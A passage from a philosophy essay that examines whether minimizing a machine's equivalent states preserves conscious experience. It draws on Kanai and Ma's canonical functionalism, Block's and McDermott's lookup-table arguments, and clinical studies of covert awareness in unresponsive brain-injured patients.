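*b*(*x*, *w*) = *o*(*δ\**(*x*, *w*)).

Two states are equivalent, written *x* ~ *y*, if *b*(*x*, *w*) = *b*(*y*, *w*) for every *w*. The canonical functional structure of the system is then

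Can(*S*) = *R*/~,

which means the reachable states, sorted into groups of equivalent ones. This is the minimal machine.

It keeps the old machine's transitions, since equivalent states always lead to equivalent states.

Kanai and Ma consider two deterministic systems, *S* and *T*, with the same possible inputs and outputs. They prove that if *S* and *T* have the same complete behaviour from their starting states, then Can(*S*) and Can(*T*) are isomorphic, so they differ only in the names of their states. The proof shows that both match the machine of residual behaviours, which depends only on their shared behaviour. Kanai and Ma note that this is close to the classical results on minimization, and they claim novelty only for proposing that functionalist theories of consciousness should be about the quotient.

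They also compare it with causal states in computational mechanics, a field that studies structure in random processes. Suppose a source emits 0s and 1s. After a 1 it always emits a 0, and after a 0 it emits either symbol with equal probability. To predict the source as well as possible, we only need its last symbol. Histories ending in 0 therefore form one causal state, and histories ending in 1 form another. The causal states and their transitions make up an ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts the process as well as its whole past allows. Like the minimal automaton, it is unique under certain assumptions.

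Computational mechanics typically groups the observed histories of a process, whereas Kanai and Ma group the internal states of a system that receives inputs. A forecaster aims to predict, so it loses nothing by merging histories that lead to the same predictions. But the success of ε-machines as predictive models doesn't show whether a conscious system would lose anything by merging its own states.

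### From the same future to the same experience

The claim about consciousness needs one more symbol. *C*(*S*, *x*) stands for any consciousness-relevant property of system *S* in state *x*. Kanai and Ma allow this to include whether the state is conscious, its level of consciousness and the quality or content of the experience, so their claim covers both the amount and the character of experience. They hold that if a state *x* of *S* and a state *y* of *T* have the same complete future behaviour, then

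*C*(*S*, *x*) = *C*(*T*, *y*).

They also express this as

*C*(*S*, *x*) = *Ĉ*([*x*]).

The hat marks a function that takes a group of equivalent states as input instead of a single state. The equation means that the property depends only on the group, not on which member the system is in. If the four-state machine had experiences, being in a would feel exactly like being in b.

Kanai and Ma treat the two formulas as equivalent, but they are equivalent only if *Ĉ* is the same function for every system. Otherwise, the second formula compares states only within one system. Someone could accept that a and b feel the same because the machine could never respond differently in them, but deny that the two-state machine feels the same as the four-state one. Minimization replaces one machine with another, so concluding that it preserves experience requires a comparison between systems.

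That comparison also applies to unreachable states. State a has the same future in the five-state machine as in the four-state one, so once the five-state machine has left e, which it can never re-enter, losing e would make no difference to its experience.

The paper presents all this conditionally. It doesn't claim to show that functionalism is true or that functional organization is sufficient for consciousness. It also doesn't say which canonical structures are conscious, which it calls the deepest question still open for functionalists. Nor does it infer from the verbal skill of current AI systems that any of them is conscious. Its verdict on lookup tables, which can share a minimal machine with a very different system, is also conditional.

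Even as a claim about what functionalists should believe, the proposal isn't supported by the worry about arbitrary labels, because the four-state machine's transitions don't depend on labels either. Kanai and Ma list storing information among the facts about a system that labels do not create. The switch for 0s stores information, and it would still flip at every 0 whatever an observer called its positions. The two-state machine is distinctive because any system with the same behaviour shares it, but this is a reason to prefer it only if we already think that systems with the same behaviour should get the same verdict.

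### Is this behaviourism?

Kanai and Ma deny that their view is behaviourism. They use "behaviour" to mean everything a system would do under every possible sequence of inputs, not only what it actually does. This does distinguish their view from those that identify minds with actual behaviour. Two people who sit silently through the same concert behave alike, but they might answer differently if asked whether they enjoyed it.

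But behaviourists can also appeal to what people would do. Putnam thinks functionalism collapses into the view that to have given mental states is "simply to possess certain behavior dispositions", as he puts it in a passage that Shagrir quotes. The function *b*(*x*, *w*) is a complete list of such dispositions. Since Can(*S*) is built from these lists, systems with the same dispositions have the same canonical structure.

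A defender might reply that the canonical structure has internal states and transitions, while a list of dispositions does not. But we can construct those states and transitions from the list. If input *i* takes *x* to another state, that state's response to *w* is *b*(*x*, *iw*), the response of *x* to *i* followed by *w*. So anyone with the complete list for the starting state could write out the entire canonical structure without looking inside the machine. The structure's states organize the dispositions and add no information about the machine's internals.

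Canonical functionalism avoids one standard problem for behaviourism. A person who wants water will go to the fridge only if she believes there is water in it, so we can't define wanting water as a disposition to go to the fridge. A state in Can(*S*) covers the system's whole condition, including the analogues of what it wants and what it believes, so the problem doesn't arise. But canonical functionalism still gives the inside of the system no role beyond producing behaviour. It also gives no account of individual mental states, such as one pain or one belief, which functionalists wanted to define by their relations to each other.

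The lack of parts is a problem for Kanai and Ma's own suggestions about what might make a structure conscious, which include integration, self-modelling and global availability (many of a system's processes being able to use the same information). We can measure some properties of a minimal machine, such as how many differences in the past still matter to the future. But global availability is a relation between parts, and the two groups {a, b} and {c, d} have no parts. Different ways of building the two-state machine could differ in global availability.

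Kanai and Ma (May 2026) also present their view as a sharper version of Chalmers's principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experience, but it is a much stronger principle. Systems with the same fine-grained organization will have the same minimal machine under a matching interface, but many systems with the same minimal machine have different organizations. Chalmers used the uniqueness of the minimal machine to argue that functionalists must give something up to avoid behaviourism, whereas Kanai and Ma accept the step he wanted to block.

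### Choosing the interface

The quotient depends on an interface, however, and the interface can include more than speech and movement. According to Kanai and Ma, someone who thinks that experience depends on metabolism, embodiment or causal integration should add these to the interface, or to an enriched version of the structure. They think this shows where a theory of consciousness has to make a substantive commitment, not that the construction is arbitrary.

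Suppose that two brain states would always lead to the same speech and movement, but a scanner could distinguish them. Canonical functionalism implies that they feel the same if the interface covers only speech and movement. If the interface also includes the scanner's readings, the states are no longer equivalent, and the theory allows them to feel the same or different.

If the interface included every physical detail, no two physically different states would ever merge, and the principle would imply only that physically identical systems have the same experience. Most critics of functionalism would accept that. A narrower interface makes the principle stronger but easier to doubt, since it is more likely to leave out something that matters.

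I think this leaves the decision to another theory. A state is redundant only relative to an interface, so whether merging redundant states preserves experience depends on whether the interface captures everything that experience depends on. Canonical functionalism implies a definite answer once we have settled that, but it doesn't help us settle it. It is still useful because under it anyone who thinks the switch for 0s matters has to say so, and because it rules out appeals to how an observer interprets the machine.

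The choice of timescale is another difficulty. Nobody can test a brain's response to every possible sequence of inputs, so Kanai and Ma expect real applications to use approximate, probabilistic or finite-horizon versions of the quotient. These can lack two attractive features of the exact version, well-defined transitions and a unique result. If we grouped the five-state machine's states only by their present output, a, b and e would form one group, but input 1 would send its members to different groups, so the group would have no single next state. If we merged states whose responses are similar, a might be close enough to b, and b to c, without a being close enough to c. Then there might be several equally good ways to form the groups, and no unique minimal machine.

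### Adding the mechanism

Kanai and Ma soon changed their position. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (June 2026), they call the original construction "incomplete" and compare it to a behavioural criterion. They now think it probably misses differences in internal mechanism that matter to consciousness, including those between the recurrent and unfolded systems in the unfolding argument.

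Their new version compares states by more than their outputs. Two states are equivalent only if they would give the same sequence of readings for every combination of an admissible intervention on the system (internal or external), a possible continuation of the inputs, and a set of parts that could be read together. The result is the mechanism-enriched canonical structure, MCan(*P*), where *P* is the physical system. If the only reading is the ordinary output and the only interventions are ordinary inputs, it reduces to the original quotient.

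We can apply this to the four-state machine, treating its two switches as parts. If we can read the switch for 0s, a and b give different readings immediately, so MCan keeps all four states. If we can flip that switch by hand but can read only the word "even" or "odd", flipping it doesn't change the word, so a and b still merge. Whether they merge therefore depends on whether a reading of the switch is admissible.

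Kanai and Ma say that admissible interventions and readings must belong to the system's own physical organization. The switch seems to qualify, since it is a physical part that responds reliably to inputs. Minimizing the machine would then fail to preserve its enriched structure, which would reverse the verdict of the original proposal. But they also allow coarser descriptions. They call a grouping of physical states intrinsic if physical causes support the transitions between groups, interventions have systematic effects, the names of the variables don't matter, causal roles define the groups, and each group determines the next one given the input and intervention. Grouping the machine's states into four seems to meet these conditions, and so does grouping them into two. Kanai and Ma say that whether an intrinsic grouping is relevant to consciousness is a further question.

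The new version also lacks some of the old one's mathematical support. Kanai and Ma say that the minimality and uniqueness results of computational mechanics carry over to the original quotient but not directly to MCan. Whether similar results hold for MCan is an open problem.

Perhaps evidence could tell us which description to use. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, distinguish the arbitrary labelling of states from the choice of a system's boundary, variables and possible interventions. They argue that this choice depends on theory but isn't arbitrary, because it can be wrong. For example, interventions might not reveal the causal dependencies that a description predicts, or the description might obscure stable relations that a rival description captures.

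This is a reasonable standard for causal descriptions, but it doesn't determine which causal facts matter to experience. Both descriptions of the four-state machine make only true predictions. The two-state description obscures a stable relation, the flipping of the switch for 0s. But if that were enough to reject it, we would also have to reject the four-state description for leaving out the voltages inside the switches, and a description of the voltages for leaving out the electrons.

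Ma and Kanai think that once we have chosen the boundary, variables and interventions, the system's own dynamics can determine the level of detail. One example they give is the canonical functional structure. Another is to choose the level with the most effective information, a measure associated with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. To calculate it, we start a machine in a random state, with every state equally likely, let it take one step, and measure how much information the new state gives about the starting state.

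On input 0, the four-state machine goes from a to b, b to a, c to d and d to c. From the new state we can work out which of the four states we chose, which is 2 bits of information. The two-state machine stays where it is on input 0, so from its new state we can work out which of two states we chose, which is 1 bit. The amounts are the same for input 1. Selecting the level of detail by effective information therefore keeps the switch for 0s, while selecting it by future outputs deletes the switch. Ma and Kanai accept that different criteria can select different levels in the same system, and here the two criteria differ on exactly the states that minimization merges.

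## A giant lookup table and a small program with the same behaviour

Machines with the same minimal form can differ far more than the four-state and two-state parity machines, which differ by only one idle switch. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would hold a sensible hour-long conversation just by looking up what to say next.

### A conversation on tape

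Block begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. A typist can produce only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge replies C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

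In a version that stores less, the programmers write one reply to each thing the judge might say first. Under each reply they list everything the judge might say next, with one reply to each, and so on until the hour runs out. This gives a branching tree, and the machine only has to keep track of its place in it. Because every reply is fixed in advance, the tree is a deterministic automaton with one state, or node, for each possible history of the judge's remarks.

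Block thinks such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, and he is arguing against the view that this is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity, but a programmer thought of any pun it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. But in a footnote he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, since its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort".

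This is a verdict about thought. Experience is a further question, although anyone who finds the machine mindless will probably deny it experience too.

Nobody could build the machine. Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replies that he needs only logical possibility, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, calculates how long a test such a machine could physically pass, given the capacity of space and time to hold and transmit information. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarizes his result, which is a few seconds at most.

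### Counting the nodes

A table that reports whether the number of 1s so far is even works the same way, and it has few enough nodes to count. Suppose it accepts up to ten inputs, each 0 or 1. It has one node for each possible history of inputs. An eleventh input sends it to a stopped state, and it displays nothing from then on.

| Inputs received | Nodes | Classes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
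| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 to 9 | 1,016 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Total | 2,047 | 21 |

After ten inputs, half of the 1,024 nodes display "even" and half display "odd". Any further input stops the machine, so these nodes merge into two states. After nine inputs, a node's parity alone determines which of those two states each input leads to, so the 512 nodes there also merge into two. The same reasoning applies to each earlier level after the single starting node. The minimal machine therefore has two states for each of the ten levels, plus the starting state and the stopped state, for a total of 22.

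A node after nine inputs never merges with a node after ten, even if both display "even", because one more input stops one machine and not the other. A table for *n* inputs has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, which form 2*n* + 1 classes. For a hundred inputs, that is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ nodes and 201 classes.

An endless table would minimize to two states, because all the nodes displaying "even" would give the same outputs for any further inputs, as would all the nodes displaying "odd". The result is the obvious compact program for the job, a switch that flips at every 1. The ten-input table does not minimize to this switch, because the switch would keep answering after the tenth input.

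We can remove the mismatch by changing either the program or the table. If we add a counter that shuts the program down after ten inputs, the program has exactly the 22 states of the merged table. If we instead make the table loop, an eleventh input leads from each bottom node back to some higher node with the correct parity. The looped table still has 2,047 nodes, but it never stops, and it merges into two states. Block considers a loop for conversation too. If human memory held no more than two hundred years of talk, the programmers might join the ends of the strings to their beginnings after a thousand years.

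Ignoring the table's edge doesn't work so well. Suppose we count two nodes as equivalent whenever they agree for as long as both can still respond. A bottom node has only its present word left, so it would agree with any node that displays that word, including two nodes that later disagree with each other. A table of conversations would contain many such pairs, with no single correct way to merge them.

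Aunt Bertha's tree also contains vast numbers of equivalent nodes. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) estimates that even a judge with a limited vocabulary could type about 10³⁶⁷ different messages at each turn. With fifty turns, the tree has about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ nodes. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which looks like a slip, but the conclusion below holds with either figure.) Nothing follows the last turn, so two nodes there are equivalent if they hold the same reply. If a reply can have at most 500 characters, there are fewer than 10⁴³⁰⁰ possible replies, even if we distinguish them by the millisecond at which each character appears. On average, then, well over 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ final nodes share each reply.

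Earlier in the conversation, nodes merge when the difference between their histories will never again affect what Bertha says. McDermott describes this merging as a kind of forgetting. But if the judge gives his name as Pradeep on one branch and Michio on another, the nodes stay separate as long as he could still ask Bertha what his name is. A program would handle both branches by storing the name in one memory slot.

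The compact program therefore has relatively few parts but a huge number of states. McDermott points out that about 60,000 binary digits, or a few pages of text, are enough to identify any node of the whole tree, because the number of digits needed is only the logarithm of the number of nodes. Merging the tree's nodes would still leave an astronomically large state diagram, which the program can implement because a modest number of switches has an astronomical number of combined settings.

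### If merging always preserves experience

Suppose a compact program converses as Bertha would and is conscious. We add a timer that stops it after an hour, and compare it with a lookup table that gives the same replies after the same delays. Because the two behave identically, they have the same minimal machine. If merging equivalent states always preserves experience, the program and the table both have the same experience as that machine, so the table feels exactly what the program feels at the same point in the conversation.

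Kanai and Ma accept this inference as a conditional. They set aside a simple table that maps only the current input to an output, because it can't keep track of a conversation. A table with an entry for every history and a rule leading from each entry to the next would realize the minimal machine. A functionalist who thinks the minimal machine determines whether a system is conscious can't reject this table just because it is a table. Kanai and Ma don't claim that lookup tables are conscious, but they ask anyone who denies it to name the property the table lacks.

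Other philosophers would treat the same inference as a reductio of the claim that merging redundant states preserves experience. If the program has experience and the table has none, merging must either end the program's experience or create experience in the table, because it turns both into the same machine.

The reductio is only as strong as our confidence that the table has no experience. Block's diagnosis of his machine is also disputed: *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, explains its lack of intelligence. If so, a compact program with identical behaviour would also be unintelligent, and the table would be no evidence that merging states changes anything.

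### What the table might lack

Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires. He suggests this richness may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't say much more.

The richness the table lacks doesn't show up in the state diagram. Each node of the tree determines the whole history so far, and that history determines which state the compact program would be in. On Chalmers's account of implementation for simple automata, a device that runs the table therefore implements the program's automaton too. Effective information, the measure from the previous section, is higher for the ten-input table with its stopped state (about 6.0 bits) than for the 22-state machine (about 4.2 bits). What the table lacks must lie in how it gets from one state to the next, or in the parts that carry out those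 transitions.

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, makes this the basis of an argument that covers every possible theory of consciousness. A theory must base its predictions on a system's internals, its behaviour, or a mixture of the two. A lookup table only matches an input to an entry and reads out the output, so its internals give a theory almost nothing on which to base a prediction. Hoel argues that the information in the entries doesn't solve this problem. If stored information is enough, books could be conscious, and if the entries matter because they are available to guide behaviour, the theory is behaviourist after all. He concludes that tables have minimal potential for consciousness, and he proposes redesigning artificial neural networks to be more like them, to make the networks less likely to be conscious.

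The argument depends on how we describe the table. Looking up a whole conversation in one step involves very little internal activity. A table arranged as a tree must store its current position and update it at every turn, so a theory of consciousness based on memory could apply to it. But the update is the same simple operation whatever the conversation is about.

Other recent proposals give larger tables lower scores. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each a score of log₂ *m* divided by *mb*, which shrinks towards zero as the table grows. The parity table, with one bit in each of its 2,047 entries, would score about 0.005. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) divides the output that a system successfully produces over a fixed period by all the output it has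 stored, and offers the result as a measure of consciousness. This ratio also tends to zero as the table grows.

Merging equivalent nodes would raise the score on a measure like this, because the machine would store less and give the same answers. But it is odd to make the machine's experience during one conversation depend on how many other conversations it could have had. Block notes that the programmers could discard branches once the judge can no longer reach them. After five inputs, the parity table would need only 63 of its nodes. Its score would rise as branches were discarded, although the machine would look up each answer exactly as before.

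Kanai and Ma later argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that a table, whatever its size, shares the program's experience only if it physically realizes the same internal mechanisms, including their responses to intervention. An engineer could change the name stored in the program from Pradeep to Michio, which would alter every later answer that uses it. The table has no single place where the name is stored, so the same change would mean moving to a different branch or rewriting a huge number of entries.

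### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott thinks philosophers have been far too quick to call the table mindless. He argues that it could be an optimized version of a mind, in the sense that a compiler optimizes a program. He assumes that cognitive science might one day produce a computational model of a person that accounts for everything except phenomenal experience, so his argument, like Block's, concerns thought and belief, and extending it to experience would take a further step.

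The parity program shows how the optimization works. It stores one value, *p*, which starts as "even". In each round it reads an input, flips *p* if the input is 1, and displays *p*. An optimizer can create a separate branch for each possible first input. In the branch for 0, *p* must be "even", so the optimizer replaces the instructions for updating and displaying *p* with an instruction to display "even". In the branch for 1, it does the same with "odd". Each branch then splits in two for the second input, and so on. After ten rounds, *p* has disappeared and the program contains 2,046 fixed words, one for each possible sequence of one to ten inputs.

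McDermott proves that one can do the same to a model of Aunt Bertha that runs for an hour. The model reads a message, reacts to it using a store of beliefs, updates the store and repeats. The optimizer branches on every message the judge could type, works out the reaction in each branch, fixes any random choices in advance, and subtracts the time used from the time remaining. The process ends because time runs out in every branch, and the result is Block's table. The model might store the fact that Bertha's husband is called Herb just once. The table has no such record, and instead repeats the answer "Herb" in every branch where the judge asks for his name.

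McDermott then asks at what point in this series of changes the program stopped being intelligent. The program's abilities never change, and he finds no plausible stopping point. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table.

Unrolling reverses minimization by splitting each state into one copy for every history that leads to it. In the ten-input example, the state "odd, with three inputs left" becomes 64 nodes. Hoel expects the potential for consciousness to fall as a system becomes more like a table, so he and McDermott disagree about the same transformation.

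### Does anything survive in both directions?

The lack of a sharp line doesn't settle the matter, because many real differences come about gradually. The same reply applies to arguments that replace neurons one at a time. Each step of the unrolling also removes something definite. If we unroll only the first five rounds of the parity program, we get 62 stored words and 32 branches, each of which then runs the ordinary program with the right value of *p*. Someone who ties the mind to processing could say that a half-unrolled Bertha isn't conscious for the first half hour but is conscious for the second, with apparent memories of the first. This is a strange result, but the line isn't arbitrary, because it falls where the stored answers end and the ordinary program starts.

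To fill in a branch, the optimizer must work out how the model, with known beliefs, would react to a known message, which amounts to running the model. Over the whole tree, it runs Bertha through every possible conversation. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", but he also rules out a table that actors have recorded in advance, because he thinks it would only transmit the actors' mental states after a delay. If running the model is enough for mental states, the optimizer's table seems to be the same kind of recording.

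The most serious difficulty is that the optimizer can turn different minds into the same table. Suppose one model loves talking about Tolkien, while another finds Tolkien tedious but deliberately and perfectly hides this for the hour, matching the first model down to the delays between keystrokes. If optimizing preserves a model's mental states, the resulting table both enjoys the conversation and finds it tedious. McDermott can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the two models differed mentally.

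He seems close to accepting that. He says that at the end of the process "we are in behaviorist heaven", because any belief of Bertha's corresponds to a vast but finite list of ways she would behave. He thinks behaviourism failed because nobody could complete such lists, whereas with finitely many conversations one can. But a complete list can still be the wrong account of a belief, because the Tolkien lover and the pretender have identical lists even though the pretender doesn't like Tolkien.

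Minimization has the same problem, because the two models also reduce to the same minimal machine. If suppressing boredom feels like something, and feels different from enjoyment, then merging states can't leave both experiences unchanged. This argument doesn't depend on whether lookup tables are conscious.

The timer makes this worse. Suppose the program has one reply left, which will be "Goodbye, dear" whether the judge has been charming or has just hurt Bertha's feelings. If she had longer, the hurt might come out in a later remark. Because the timer is about to stop her, the two states lead to the same behaviour, and anyone who thinks merging always preserves experience must say they feel the same. But it is hard to believe that a timer that hasn't gone off yet could turn hurt into contentment.

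The argument that the table shares the program's experience also assumed that an unfired timer changes nothing. A conscious program without a timer has a different future from a finite table, so the principle about merging doesn't connect the two without that assumption. But if hurt and contentment feel different in the untimed program, the assumption contradicts the principle. The looped or endless table avoids the problem because it matches the program without a timer.

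A defender could widen the interface to count a racing pulse or some internal reading as output, so that the hurt shows there. Or she could compare states by what the program would do if no timer stopped it. The hurt Bertha and the contented one would then count as different, but so would the program and the finite table, because the table gives no output after its last entry.

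## Patients who are aware but cannot respond

Neurologists also face the choice of outputs in practice. Some people with severe brain injuries never move when asked to, but their brain activity changes in the expected way when they are asked to imagine moving. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 review of what such patients may experience, notes that physical movement has traditionally been the only reliable proxy for awareness. A doctor who relies on it counts only speech and movement as outputs, so two patients who lie still look the same even if one of them is listening.

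### Evidence from brain signals

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had survived a road accident five months earlier. She met the criteria for the vegetative state, in which people have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. The researchers scanned her brain with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, the scans showed activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. When they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home, the scans showed activity in regions involved in finding one's way. Healthy volunteers given the same instructions showed the same patterns.

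Her brain activity lasted for about thirty seconds, until the researchers told her to rest. An automatic response to the single word "tennis", with no awareness, is unlikely to last that long.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for the same ability in 353 adults at six centres. Staff assessed each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days of that assessment, they gave the patient a task, such as imagining tennis or a hand opening and closing, and recorded brain activity with fMRI, scalp electrodes (EEG) or both. Of the 241 patients who neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded to the task in their brain activity. The rate was 20% (28 of 140) among patients in a coma or vegetative state and 32% (32 of 101) among those who showed some other sign of awareness,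 such as following an object with their eyes.

The rate was higher among patients who had both fMRI and EEG tests. In that group, 36 of 79 responded (46%), compared with 11 of 61 (18%) with fMRI alone and 13 of 101 (13%) with EEG alone. Some of this gap may come from differences between the patients in each group, or from the extra chance of a false positive from a second test.

The tests also miss some aware patients. Only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who followed commands or spoke at the bedside showed a response in their brain activity, perhaps because the tasks demand more memory and sustained attention than squeezing a hand, so the true rate of covert awareness among the study's patients could be higher than 25%. The rate could be lower among patients outside the study, since patients with long-standing injuries had to survive and reach a research centre to take part. The measured rate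 also ranged from 2% to 45% between centres.

EEG tests for covert command-following can also produce false positives. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) tested reimplementations of ten published EEG analyses on recordings of patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false. Seven analyses classified at most 6.9% of patients as positive, but the other three classified 13.8%, 22.2% and 23.3% as positive, with similar results in 730 new patients. The worst of them, a 2011 method that compares EEG frequencies, is among those Bodien and colleagues cite. With corrected statistics, it classified only 0.8% of the new patients as positive and still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting.

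This is a reason to treat the figure of 25% as approximate. As Gorenshtein and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the patients in the original studies were false positives. It also has no bearing on the eleven patients whom Bodien and colleagues identified with fMRI alone.

### One state or many

None of these researchers discusses minimization, so the application that follows isn't theirs. In a toy model, a patient imagines tennis, her home or nothing, and is either calm or afraid, which gives six states. The requests "tennis", "home" and "rest" determine what she imagines, a frightening remark makes her afraid, and a reassuring one calms her. She starts out calm and imagining nothing.

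Suppose only muscle movements count as output, and no input could ever produce one. All six states then have the same output, "still", and every input leads to a state with that output. As with the prime tester, minimization starts with one group and never splits it, so the minimal machine has a single state, whatever the patient is imagining or feeling.

A stone that receives the same inputs as the patient has the same minimal machine. If this is the right interface and only the minimal machine matters to experience, the patient feels whatever the stone feels. Chalmers's principle (++) doesn't avoid this conclusion. Its clause about behaviour normally excludes the one-state automaton, but one state is enough for the behaviour of someone who can never move.

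Few real patients are known to be so completely cut off. In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) filmed 37 comatose patients and played them commands such as "open your eyes". Their software tracked facial pores to within about 0.2 millimetres. It detected responses to that command in 30 of 36 patients, compared with 25 for clinical examination, and detected them 4.1 days earlier on average. So even if only muscle movements count as outputs, whether a patient responds depends on how small a movement is counted.

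The result changes if the patient might recover. Suppose we add an input that restores her movement and speech, after which she says what she is imagining and whether she is afraid. The model now has twelve states, six before recovery and six after. If recovery leaves her mind as it was, the six earlier states lead to six different statements, and nothing merges. If recovery takes months and only the fear lasts that long, the earlier states merge into two, calm and afraid, which leaves eight. If she remembers nothing and is always calm afterward, the earlier states merge into one, which leaves seven, and the minimized model no longer distinguishes fear from calm before recovery.

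Some patients like her do recover. *Detecting cognitive motor dissociation by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* used light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Six months later, 3 of the 7 patients who responded covertly had a favourable outcome, compared with 1 of the 32 others. The numbers are very small, and three of the seven were still at the second-lowest point on an eight-point scale. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* found covert responses in 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients, but no statistically significant link between these responses and following commands within a week.

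If we count recovery, two patients with identical brains can differ in which states they have. Say both are paralysed by damage to the nerves that lead to their muscles, but only the first patient's nerves can heal. Fear and calm are then different states for the first patient and the same state for the second. Aunt Bertha's timer raised the same difficulty. We could also count the chance that a surgeon implants a device that reads the second patient's brain and lets her speak, but then we would already be counting signals from the brain as possible outputs.

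If brain signals count as output from the start, the patient doesn't need to recover. Suppose a scanner shows only which of the three things she is imagining. The six states then merge into three, because the scanner can't detect whether she is afraid. We could separate the calm and frightened states by adding a reading that detects fear. We could also keep the same scanner and ask her to imagine tennis if she is afraid and her home if she is not. The calm patient and the frightened one would then produce different signals, so all six states would remain. The minimal machine therefore depends on what we can ask the patient as well as on what we can measure.

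| Interface | States in the model | States after minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle movements, with no possible recovery | 6 | 1 |
| Muscle movements, with a recovery that preserves imagery and fear | 12 | 12 |
| Muscle movements, with a recovery that preserves only fear | 12 | 8 |
| Muscle movements, with a recovery that preserves neither | 12 | 7 |
| A scanner that shows imagery | 6 | 3 |
| The same scanner, with the request about fear | 6 | 6 |

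### Moving the boundary inward

In his reply to Putnam, Chalmers argues that an automaton without inputs is too simple to describe a mind, because from any starting state it can only run through one fixed sequence of states. He thinks this holds even for a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whom someone might describe as having a mind but no inputs or outputs. This person still implements an automaton with inputs, he argues, because their state would change in the right ways if they received inputs. Chalmers counts stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the input, instead of patterns of light. He says this "simply moves the boundary inward", and that we can deal with outputs in a similar way.

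Chalmers needs only to show that the person's mind could have gone through other states, so the exact location of the boundary isn't very important to his argument. But it matters a great deal for minimization, because moving the boundary inward turns internal activity into output and may separate states that would otherwise merge. If signals from the brain to the spinal cord count as output, a patient who tries to say that she is afraid produces a different output from one who tries to say that she is calm. If activity in the supplementary motor area counts, imagining tennis is an output even if the patient never tries to move.

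If we continue, every neuron eventually becomes an output. Minimization could still remove firing patterns that the brain can never reach, and it could merge states that differ only inside neurons, in ways that never affect firing. But it couldn't merge states with different firing patterns, so it could merge very little.

### Where the boundary could stop

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, counts a person's inputs and outputs at the sensory neurons through which the brain receives signals directly from the body and the motor neurons through which it sends signals back. He compares these neurons to a radio's antenna, which could exist even if it never received a signal. On his view, any system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as yours has the same mental properties as you, whatever wiring lies between. A patient whose brain is intact but whose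 nerves no longer reach her muscles still has these neurons, so her states still differ if they would lead her to try to say or do different things.

But an injury can also lie inside the boundary. Cheng and colleagues note that a patient may fail to follow commands because of a fault at any step between hearing and moving. If the fault stopped every intention before it reached the motor neurons that Pelczar counts as outputs, those neurons would behave the same way whatever the patient imagined, and her minimal machine would again have one state. We could move the boundary inward past the damage, but another patient's damage might lie further in.

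We could instead count as an output whatever the patient can control on purpose. This fits Owen's patient, who imagined tennis when the researchers asked her to and stopped when they told her to rest. It would also exclude a neuron whose firing nobody can influence at will. But this definition is circular for a functionalist who wants to explain the mind in terms of inputs and outputs, because doing something on purpose is already a mental notion.

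A theory of consciousness could also settle the choice. The enriched structure in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* allows this because the theory determines which readings and interventions count. For example, some theories hold that consciousness depends on a shared workspace that makes information available to many specialized processes. Under such a theory, the relevant effects would include how disrupting the workspace changes what those processes can use. This could set the boundary well short of treating every neuron as an output. As with canonical functionalism, though, which states are redundant would then depend on the theory.

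Chalmers also gives an answer that does not require drawing a boundary. A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) can have a complex structure even without inputs or outputs, because its rules specify what would happen if one part, such as a neuron, were in a different state. Chalmers suggests that the paralysed person may have a mind because his brain implements such a CSA. If so, ordinary minimization would discard the structure his mind depends on, because it merges all the states of a CSA without outputs into one, however its parts interact.

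### Awareness that leaves no trace

All the evidence of covert awareness comes from people who responded. Imagining tennis on request is itself a response, and a scanner can detect it only because brain activity changes. Patients who showed no change may have been unaware, or aware but too tired to keep up the task or unable to understand the request. Gorenshtein and colleagues also note that a negative result doesn't exclude awareness.

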